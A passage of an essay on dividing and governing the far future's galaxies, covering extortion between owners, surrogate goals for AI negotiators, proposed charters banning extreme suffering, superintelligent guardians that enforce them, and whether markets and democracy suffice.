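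The minority shouldn't count on generosity either. Forethought estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income, though they could afford to give much more.

### Goods that everyone values a little

A large number of owners could do better by pooling their resources. In Forethought's essay on moral public goods, a million people own a galaxy each, and if they act separately, they all use their galaxies to simulate copies of themselves. If they all switch to a shared good that everybody values a little, such as flourishing civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much as the copies, and is a thousand times better off.

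This depends on people having different private wishes. Paperclip lovers presumably value one another's paperclips, so they would behave more like a single owner with 90% of the galaxies than a million owners with one each. If they valued the shared good a thousandth as much as paperclips, they would lose nearly everything they had by joining the pool. If they didn't value it at all, they would have no reason to join.

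Even the million copy-makers might fail to produce the shared good, because each would prefer to keep simulating themselves while the others contribute. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI could solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but now finds this surprisingly hard. People might even alter themselves to stop caring about the shared good so that nobody could ask them to contribute. The essay's main alternative is for a government to tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for.

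A tax differs from a ban on murder because it requires people to contribute something, not only to avoid certain acts. Carlsmith asks whether a society could tax rich paperclip lovers to help many poor people who love staples, but he doesn't answer. Still, a 10% tax on twenty billion galaxies would keep two billion of them from becoming paperclips, without anyone having to judge the paperclip lovers unfit to own the rest.

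In Forethought's summary, MacAskill guesses that even with trade, a future in which humanity survives will on average be worth only about 5–10% of the best possible future.

### Alice, Bob and the mistreated animals

Trade can also go wrong by leaving one side worse off than if the other had never existed. In Forethought's example of Alice and Bob, only Bob minds the mistreatment of animals. Suppose each owns 100 galaxies, and Alice makes a binding commitment to fill one of hers with mistreated animals unless Bob gives her 20 of his. If Bob considers a galaxy of mistreated animals as bad as losing 30 galaxies, he does better by giving her the 20.

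Alice then gains 20 galaxies without touching an animal. Bob has given them up to prevent something she would otherwise have had no reason to do. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes one galaxy and he regards the result as a loss of 30 galaxies.

The settlement could add the mistreatment of animals to its list of forbidden acts. Alice would then look for something else that Bob hates and the list doesn't forbid. If Bob loves wild landscapes, she could threaten to flatten every mountain range on her planets. If he thinks servitude is degrading even for minds designed to enjoy it, she could threaten to create a trillion contented servants. Anything that somebody can't bear can be used as a threat, so no list of specific acts will cover every case.

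Conscientious people are especially exposed to extortion. Someone who cares about animals, landscapes and other people's dignity can be threatened with harm to any of them, while someone who cares only about paperclips offers few targets. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

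Threats that people do carry out could be worse still. Suppose carrying them out uses 1% of all resources, and the other 99% goes to good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one for the missing good and one for the bad. If the worst things are 100 times as bad as the best are good, that 1% subtracts 100 points, which outweighs the 99 points of good and makes the whole future worse than nothing.

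### Why a ban on threats is hard to write

A ban on all threats, whatever act they involve, is the obvious remedy, but it has to distinguish threats from ordinary bargains, which can look similar. If Paul gives up meat in return for Greg's donations to charity, Greg, like Bob, is giving something up to prevent an act he hates. But Paul ate meat because he liked it, whereas Alice planned to mistreat animals only to get something from Bob for not doing so.

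To apply that distinction, a court has to decide what Alice would have done if Bob had not been there to pay. That means judging her motives, which a conduct rule was supposed to avoid. Alice could also change the answer by changing herself. MacAskill warns in Forethought's summary that groups may be able to modify themselves so that they really do produce what others regard as bad. If Alice made herself enjoy mistreating animals, she could truthfully tell the court that Bob was fairly compensating her for giving up something she enjoyed.

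Existing law covers only part of the problem. It often punishes threats of criminal acts, especially violence, and it may release people from contracts they signed under duress. But Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Forethought notes that no legal system has yet drawn a line that rules out value-destroying threats, and takes this as a sign that drawing one objectively may be very hard. The law is even weaker against someone who threatens to withhold a great benefit. Forethought worries less about this, because a threatener can usually get more leverage with the same resources by threatening harm.

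The parties might not agree to a ban on threats even if someone could write one. The paperclip group has little to fear from threats, since the most obvious threat against it is to destroy its paperclips, which property law already forbids. By signing, it would give up a possible source of income in exchange for protection it hardly needs. It could ask Bob to compensate it for signing, but then Bob would be paying people not to threaten him.

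### Making threats less harmful

Bob could refuse to give in. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in encourages others to try the same thing, whereas a successful bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you. But carrying out a threat makes the threatener's next one more credible, so if neither side backs down, the animals suffer.

Another approach aims to reduce the harm when negotiations fail. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explore how to give AI agents a substitute goal that draws threats away from what their owners care about. For example, Bob could have an AI negotiate for him and give it the goal of preventing money from being burned. If it cared about this slightly more than about the animals, Alice would get more leverage by threatening to burn money. If the negotiations then broke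 down, some money would burn, but no animal would suffer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is working on a wider class of such measures. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes them as changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, the parties could agree to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. They wouldn't have to agree on what division is fair, which suits rivals who share few values.

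These methods protect the animals much better than they protect Bob's galaxies. They are meant to leave each side's bargaining power unchanged, so Alice can still demand 20 galaxies. She might even demand more, because a breakdown would now do less harm. DiGiovanni expects the other side to cooperate only if it can rule out such higher demands, and exactly what it would need to verify is still an open question. A substitute goal also arguably works only if Bob adopts it before he makes any other bargaining commitments.

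### When the majority bans what a minority values most

A short list of forbidden acts leaves people open to threats, but a long one gives a majority more ways to take things from a minority. The majority loses nothing by banning something it doesn't want. Forethought compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries. Most people don't value these drugs highly, a minority does, and they are arguably not very harmful to society. In the summary, MacAskill goes further and suggests that, from a hedonist's point of view, the law has arguably banned the best goods money can buy.

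Once advanced AI exists, the banned good could be a state of mind that nobody has experienced before. Suppose a tenth of the parties want to use their galaxies for machine-made bliss, and the rest find the idea disgusting. If the majority bans it and the minority has few other aims, the minority keeps its galaxies but loses most of their value.

The paperclip group is vulnerable in the same way. While it was still small, the others could have limited each person to a thousand paperclips, which hardly anyone else would have noticed. This would have prevented the catastrophic waste with a rule about conduct alone. But its purpose would have been to stop people from living by values that the majority considered worthless, and a majority willing to do that to people who value paperclips could also do it to people who value bliss or prayer.

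One safeguard would be to forbid only acts with an identifiable victim. The law would then still prohibit torture and enslavement, but not making paperclips or harmless bliss. This safeguard depends, however, on how "victim" is defined. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay predicted that if the law enforced boundaries, people would learn to describe whatever they wanted as protection against a boundary violation. The majority might claim, for instance, that seeing a galaxy full of blissful machines injured them.

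Forbidding only acts that have victims would also leave Bob defenceless against some of Alice's threats. The settlement could not forbid her to flatten a mountain range on an uninhabited planet, for example, because that act has no victim. But if the parties let Bob forbid acts merely because he can't bear them, they have to let the majority forbid bliss for the same reason. A narrow ban on making threats, separate from the list of forbidden acts, would avoid this conflict if anyone could define such a ban.

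### What nobody has to provide

A conduct rule can protect people's lives and property, but it doesn't require anyone to create anything good. Carlsmith acknowledges that a future could respect property and democratic law and still be horrifying, because love, joy, beauty and even consciousness had disappeared. In one version, all conscious beings gradually die, lose their property or fail to compete, and every step is legal. He concludes that these goods will last only if people who care about them have enough power to preserve them.

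How the parties divide the galaxies therefore matters as much as what they forbid. Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to divide them before the first probes leave, but he expects any compromise to give more powerful groups larger shares, since a group that could win a fight has no reason to accept much less than it would get by winning. If the paperclip lovers were already dominant by then, they would get most of the galaxies in the first division, and if they were still a small sect, they could buy them later.

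The parties could prevent that by capping what any one group may own, or by giving each group some galaxies that it could never sell. Such rules would treat paperclip lovers like everyone else, so they wouldn't exclude anyone for their values. But they would also block some of the best trades. In the Milky Way example, the utilitarians get nearly everything they want only because a small group is allowed to own almost all the galaxies.

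## Proposed charters that ban extreme suffering everywhere

A group that filled its galaxies with paperclips would waste them, but nobody there would suffer. Other groups might use their share to hurt people, and a settlement that left every territory to govern itself would allow this.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and colleagues, proposes a founding charter to prevent this, which it compares to an "intergalactic constitution". The most important provision would probably be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. The essay presents the charter as a natural extension of the current system, in which international law forbids human rights violations and bodies such as the International Criminal Court try, imperfectly, to enforce it.

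The ban restricts only conduct, so people who believe that sinners deserve eternal torment could have a galaxy and preach about hell there, as long as they didn't torment anyone.

### Separate territories or shared decisions

Althaus and colleagues see a dilemma in dividing up the future. If each group got a territory and made its own laws, fanatics could do as they liked in theirs, and their victims would have nobody to appeal to. MacAskill suggested a similar arrangement in 2018, when he described splitting the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade.

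The parties could instead decide together how everyone may use their resources. Fanatics would probably be a minority, so the others could vote down their worst plans. But the fanatics could still trade their votes. If two large parties were deadlocked over taxes, either might win the fanatics' support by letting them punish heretics in their own cities. Requiring a large majority for every decision would make such deals harder to pass, but could also let a small group block something nearly everyone else wanted.

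A charter lets territories govern themselves in most matters but bans a few acts, which no vote can make legal. The parties have to agree on its text, and they may not negotiate as equals. According to the essay, whoever first develops an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably does what its developers intend, will probably have extraordinary bargaining power over what the charter contains.

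### Whether fanatics should help to write it

The essay argues against giving fanatics an equal part in joint moral deliberation. Deliberation is useful because people can learn and change their minds, but fanatics are certain they are right and want to make their present values permanent.

Fanatics' aims are also hard to combine with anyone else's. No arrangement could satisfy both Jews and Nazis who want to eliminate them. Fanatics may also regard any compromise as a betrayal. Some object to much of ordinary life. The essay mentions a Saudi study group that forbade its members to watch *The Smurfs* and later became a source of recruits for al-Qaeda. People like this might consider very happy digital minds an abomination and try to stop anyone from creating them.

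Finally, fanatics' threats are easier to believe than their promises. If a man thinks you deserve to die, you will probably believe his threat to kill you but not his offer to protect you. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Two years later Hitler broke his own pact with Stalin and invaded the Soviet Union. As with Locke's sects, the other parties would need some guarantee besides the fanatics' signature.

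These are reasons to limit fanatics' influence over the charter, but they don't show that fanatics should have no territory. Althaus and colleagues point out that a system of government could give many kinds of people a say and still restrict the outcomes they may choose. They also warn that trying to disempower fanatics by any means would risk conflict.

That warning matters because there may be many fanatics. Using support for ideological violence as a rough guide, the essay estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, might qualify. The estimate relies on old surveys and depends heavily on who counts as a fanatic. But if it is even roughly right, excluding fanatics would give hundreds of millions of people a reason to fight the settlement before it took effect.

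A rule against fanatics would also fail to exclude some dangerous people. One reader of the essay argued that the Mongols killed enormous numbers of people because they wanted an empire, not because they thought their enemies were evil. Such a rule might have excluded Hitler but not Genghis Khan. A co-author replied that a pure conqueror has no reason to torture anyone forever and would be more open to a deal. That is a fair reason to fear fanatics more, but a ban on torture would apply to conquerors too.

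### How many people want a hell

The essay's survey is its most direct evidence that some people might want to build a hell. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and kept 1,084 for the analysis. They dropped people who failed an attention check, said they had not answered honestly, gave no plausible age or badly contradicted themselves. Saying that 70% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved unbearable pain forever would count as such a contradiction.

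Depending on the country, 11% to 25% of respondents met the strict test for wanting a hell, which also required wanting the punishment to last forever and apply to at least 1% of humanity. When the researchers asked whether respondents would create such a system themselves, the figures were only slightly lower, at 7–11% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan and 16–23% in the other three countries.

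Many people gave inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating a hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "forever", and about 11% met all three conditions. The Pakistani sample was the least reliable, because only 13% of the people in it had passed the screening.

Althaus and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. The questions were abstract, the samples did not represent whole populations, and some meanings may have changed in translation. People paid per survey tend to hurry, and some may have treated the question about hell as a chance to condemn evil people. The researchers counted the top three points of a seven-point scale as agreement, so someone clicking at random would have agreed 43% of the time. In the British and American samples from the recruitment site Prolific, only 18–20% agreed, so any careless answers that got past the screening probably raised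 that figure. However, a stricter sample of 748 people gave similar results, with somewhat less support for punishment.

The survey is weak evidence of what respondents would do, because they could agree with a statement without consequence, and most religious believers think that only God may send anyone to hell. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have urged people to build a hell, and most would probably consider the idea blasphemous. But the essay also points out that advanced AI could make acting on a wish almost as easy as answering a survey, because the AI would ask what its owner wanted and the owner would only have to reply.

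Even a very small chance that someone acts on this wish could matter in such a world. If 10% of eight billion people had the wish and one in a million of them acted on it, 800 people would build a hell. An exclusion rule would have to shut out 800 million people to stop those 800, assuming everyone answered the test honestly. A ban on the act would take very little from the rest, because most of them presumably care far more about their families, their faith and their own lives than about anyone's eternal punishment.

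### What the wording leaves out

The ban on extreme suffering is narrower than the list of peremptory norms. A government could kill an entire people painlessly in their sleep, or keep contented slaves, without breaking the ban, so the charter would need separate bans on genocide and enslavement.

The word "deliberately" also needs a definition. A factory owner might run digital minds in agony because they work faster that way. If "deliberately" means that suffering has to be the goal, as destroying a group has to be in genocide, the charter would not forbid this, because the owner's goal is the work. It would be better to cover anyone who knowingly causes extreme suffering.

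That wider reading would affect many more people. It would probably outlaw the cruellest kinds of animal farming, and it might apply to nature lovers who filled distant planets with forests in which most young animals starved. One reader of the essay thought the suffering of wild animals was already far worse than any ideological atrocity. An author replied that people who love nature don't want the suffering itself, and might let others remove it if they could keep the forests. A charter could require them to allow this wherever possible.

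The word "involuntary" is also meant to limit the ban. A monk could still whip himself, because he harms nobody else. But people who can design minds could design some that ask for pain. If such consent counted, a fanatic could fill a galaxy with willing victims. The charter would therefore have to invalidate consent that someone had built into a mind in order to hurt it.

The AI Futures Project faced similar problems in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. According to readers, the plan gives everyone a ticket they can sell, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Its limits on what owners may do include bans on torture and slavery.

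The supplement acknowledges that both terms are hard to define and suggests that setting the exact limits might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Open questions include what makes an experience negative and whether a painful experience should be allowed if it is necessary for a very good life. Grief is an example, since a mind that could never grieve might also be unable to love anyone.

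Slavery becomes harder to define when people can make workers. Someone might copy her own mind, alter the copy to love bookkeeping, and run it on a computer she owns. The copy never asks to leave, but it has nowhere to go and its owner can switch it off. A ban that covered only unhappy workers would allow this, but a ban on keeping workers who can't leave would prohibit it.

A reader objected that an AI able to settle these questions could probably settle most of moral philosophy soon afterwards, so the parties could ask it what an ideal civilisation looks like before negotiating. One of the scenario's writers replied that using AIs to solve such problems was basically the right approach, and that the scenario gave specific rules to make the outcome more concrete. They also agreed that AIs might not become good philosophers by default.

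The parties could start without a complete theory of suffering. They could agree at once that burning someone alive is torture, and leave grief and bookkeeping until they understood minds better. But ships might leave while the list of banned acts was still short, so the charter would need a way to send them later additions.

### Enforcing the ban in someone else's territory

Fanatics could do enormous harm with a small share of the future. The essay gives the example of a group controlling 1% of the accessible universe. If about twenty billion galaxies are within reach, that is 200 million galaxies. If the group used a thousandth of them for punishment, it would fill 200,000 galaxies with suffering.

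Fanatical governments do limited damage today because they are weak. The essay classes three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, as clearly fanatical. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Yet outsiders have not stopped the abuses in North Korea's prison camps, partly because even a poor country can inflict terrible losses on an invader. A distant galaxy might be even harder to attack.

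Governments may also not want to intervene. Wars are expensive, states are reluctant to violate one another's sovereignty, and a fanatical regime can be a useful ally, as Stalin was against Hitler. The victims may be unable to free themselves. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A government with superintelligent AI could watch its subjects far more closely than any of these regimes did.

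The essay leaves enforcement across space to later work. The closest proposal so far is Forethought's plan to put a superintelligent guardian on every ship. The guardian would have to remain stronger than anything the colony could build, so it would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligent AI. It would also stop ships from leaving without a copy of itself. Forethought argues that without guardians, some colonies are bound to go wrong because there will be so many. With a billion galaxies of a million settled stars each, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster per star would produce about a thousand disasters.

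The charter would require more surveillance than Forethought has in mind. Forethought's guardian looks for astronomical amounts of suffering and might need to monitor every large industrial facility. The charter's ban protects any sentient being, so it also covers a single mind running on a computer in somebody's basement. To enforce the ban perfectly, a guardian would have to be able to inspect every machine capable of running a mind, which many people would find intolerable even if they had nothing to hide.

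Accepting less certainty about small cases makes sense. The guardian could watch large computing centres constantly and inspect private machines only at random or after a complaint. Some torturers would escape for a while, but a local guardian could free the victim and punish the offender within days, as a police force does. Forethought similarly suggests different levels of checking for different rules.

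The guardians could also fail. If they shared one design, a single flaw could disable or corrupt them all. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. For instance, if every guardian has the same design, with a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 0.1% risk of failure everywhere. If a thousand independent designs with the same risk each guard a thousandth of the territory, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, but when any fail, it is usually only one or two.

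Whether the guardian should have one design or several depends on what it is meant to prevent. If a single failure could destroy the universe, one thoroughly tested design is safer. But suffering stays where someone inflicts it, so several designs are probably better for the charter's purposes. They make it very unlikely that torturers could operate everywhere at once.

Forethought also suggests that the guardians might switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. It concedes that this would do nothing to prevent suffering. A guardian enforcing the charter would have to stay on as long as anyone in its territory could suffer.

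Every party would therefore have to permanently accept, on its own land, a machine it could not overpower. Fanatics who think their rivals are evil would be unlikely to accept a machine those rivals had built alone, but they might accept one they had helped design and inspect, especially if it enforced a very short list of bans. The other parties would be in the best position to insist on such a machine before any ships left, while the fanatical states were still weak. German judges hope to gain the same advantage by banning a political party early, though under this kind of charter nobody would lose a share of the future for holding the wrong beliefs.

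### Burning holy books

Althaus and colleagues would probably also have the charter protect fanatics from acts that fanatics find abhorrent, such as gratuitously burning holy books. They argue that if the charter stops fanatics from creating what others consider extremely bad, it should also stop others from creating what fanatics consider extremely bad, unless there are very strong reasons to allow it.

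Such a clause would make the charter more attractive to sign. Believers who had to give up any hope of punishing heretics would at least know that nobody could burn scripture across a galaxy to mock them. Most people would lose nothing by agreeing, since hardly anyone wants to burn holy books.

But this clause protects people who can't bear to know what others are doing, whereas the ban on extreme suffering protects whoever would be in pain. Almost any act might offend somebody that badly. According to the essay, fanatics hate a huge range of behaviour, including homosexuality, divorce, music and most books. If their horror were enough to justify a ban, the charter could prohibit the happy digital minds that the essay warns fanatics might forbid.

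The clause would also give groups a reason to exaggerate their disgust, or to alter their members so that the disgust was real, since either could win them new prohibitions. If each new prohibition removed 0.5% of a typical group's remaining value, the group would have about 61% of its original value after 100 prohibitions and less than 1% after 1,000.

Much depends on how "gratuitously" is read. On a narrow reading, it covers only acts that people do because others hate them. Someone who burns a holy book for that reason would lose only the pleasure of causing distress if the act were banned, so even a long list of such bans would leave almost everything else that people value intact.

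A court would then have to decide why people acted, which is also the main difficulty with banning threats. Quran burnings show how hard this can be. In December 2023 Denmark made it a crime to treat important religious texts improperly in public, after a series of burnings angered Muslim countries and raised fears of terrorism. Some people who burn the Quran want to insult Muslims, while others say they are protesting against a religion that has harmed them. A court that believed the second group would not call the burning gratuitous, but a devout Muslim might find it just as painful.

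The parties could limit the clause by requiring any group that wants others to give up a victimless act to offer them part of its own share. This would discourage groups from inventing grievances. But it would also let people like Alice, who threatened to mistreat animals, collect compensation for giving up acts they never wanted to do, so it would work only alongside some limit on threats. Nobody should have to give up part of their share to prevent torture, because the victim has a claim to be left alone that an offended observer lacks.

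### Relying on markets and democracy

Not everyone thinks the far future needs a new kind of charter. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that ordinary liberal institutions can cope with it. They defend markets under democratic government as the best way to run even a civilisation spread across many galaxies, and think choosing good institutions matters more than working out in advance which future would be best.

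Goldstein and Salib's main historical example is Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrialisation could push down wages and concentrate wealth, but wrongly predicted a crisis that capitalism could not survive. Wages rose, governments built welfare states, and American courts broke up Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib likewise expect liberal societies to adapt to advanced AI in ways that nobody can foresee today.

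They apply the same reasoning to shares of space. They are less worried than MacAskill that whoever seizes a galaxy first will keep it forever, because owners trade and resources tend to move to the people who value them most. They oppose dividing space equally among everyone, arguing that very small holdings make deals expensive and let single owners block large projects. They also oppose common ownership, which weakens the incentive to use resources well. They prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if the first owners simply took what they could reach.

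In the imagined civilisation, planets belong to layers of federations, and larger federations have weaker rules. The widest layer has only the basic rules its members need to live in peace, and some fairly isolated planets mostly govern themselves. This is close to today's system of states, and it would probably prevent many wars. It gives less protection to someone whose own planet tortures them, because a government can keep peace with its neighbours and still run prison camps. The charter differs because its ban on extreme suffering applies at every level.

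Markets are not well suited to closing that gap. Goldstein and Salib describe harms to outsiders as failures of bargaining, which people could resolve if deals were easy enough to make. But a prisoner with no money and no way to send a message can't bargain. Outsiders could pay the government to release prisoners, but that would give it a reason to take more. Fanatics who regard trade as betrayal might refuse the money.

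Democracy offers better protection, at least where the victims can vote. Nineteenth-century workers forced governments to respond because they could strike, organise and eventually vote in large numbers. A mind that someone creates in secret to hurt it can do none of these things. The adaptation that proved Marx wrong also took decades, and a similar delay here would mean decades of agony for the victims.

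Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically, and that AIs will have to become part of the political order. They point out that AI voters would be easy to copy, so giving each one a vote could break the system. The rights to own oneself, go to court and leave don't have this problem. If every digital mind had them, much of what the charter forbids would already be illegal in any liberal society, but they would not help a mind in a territory that refused to recognise them.
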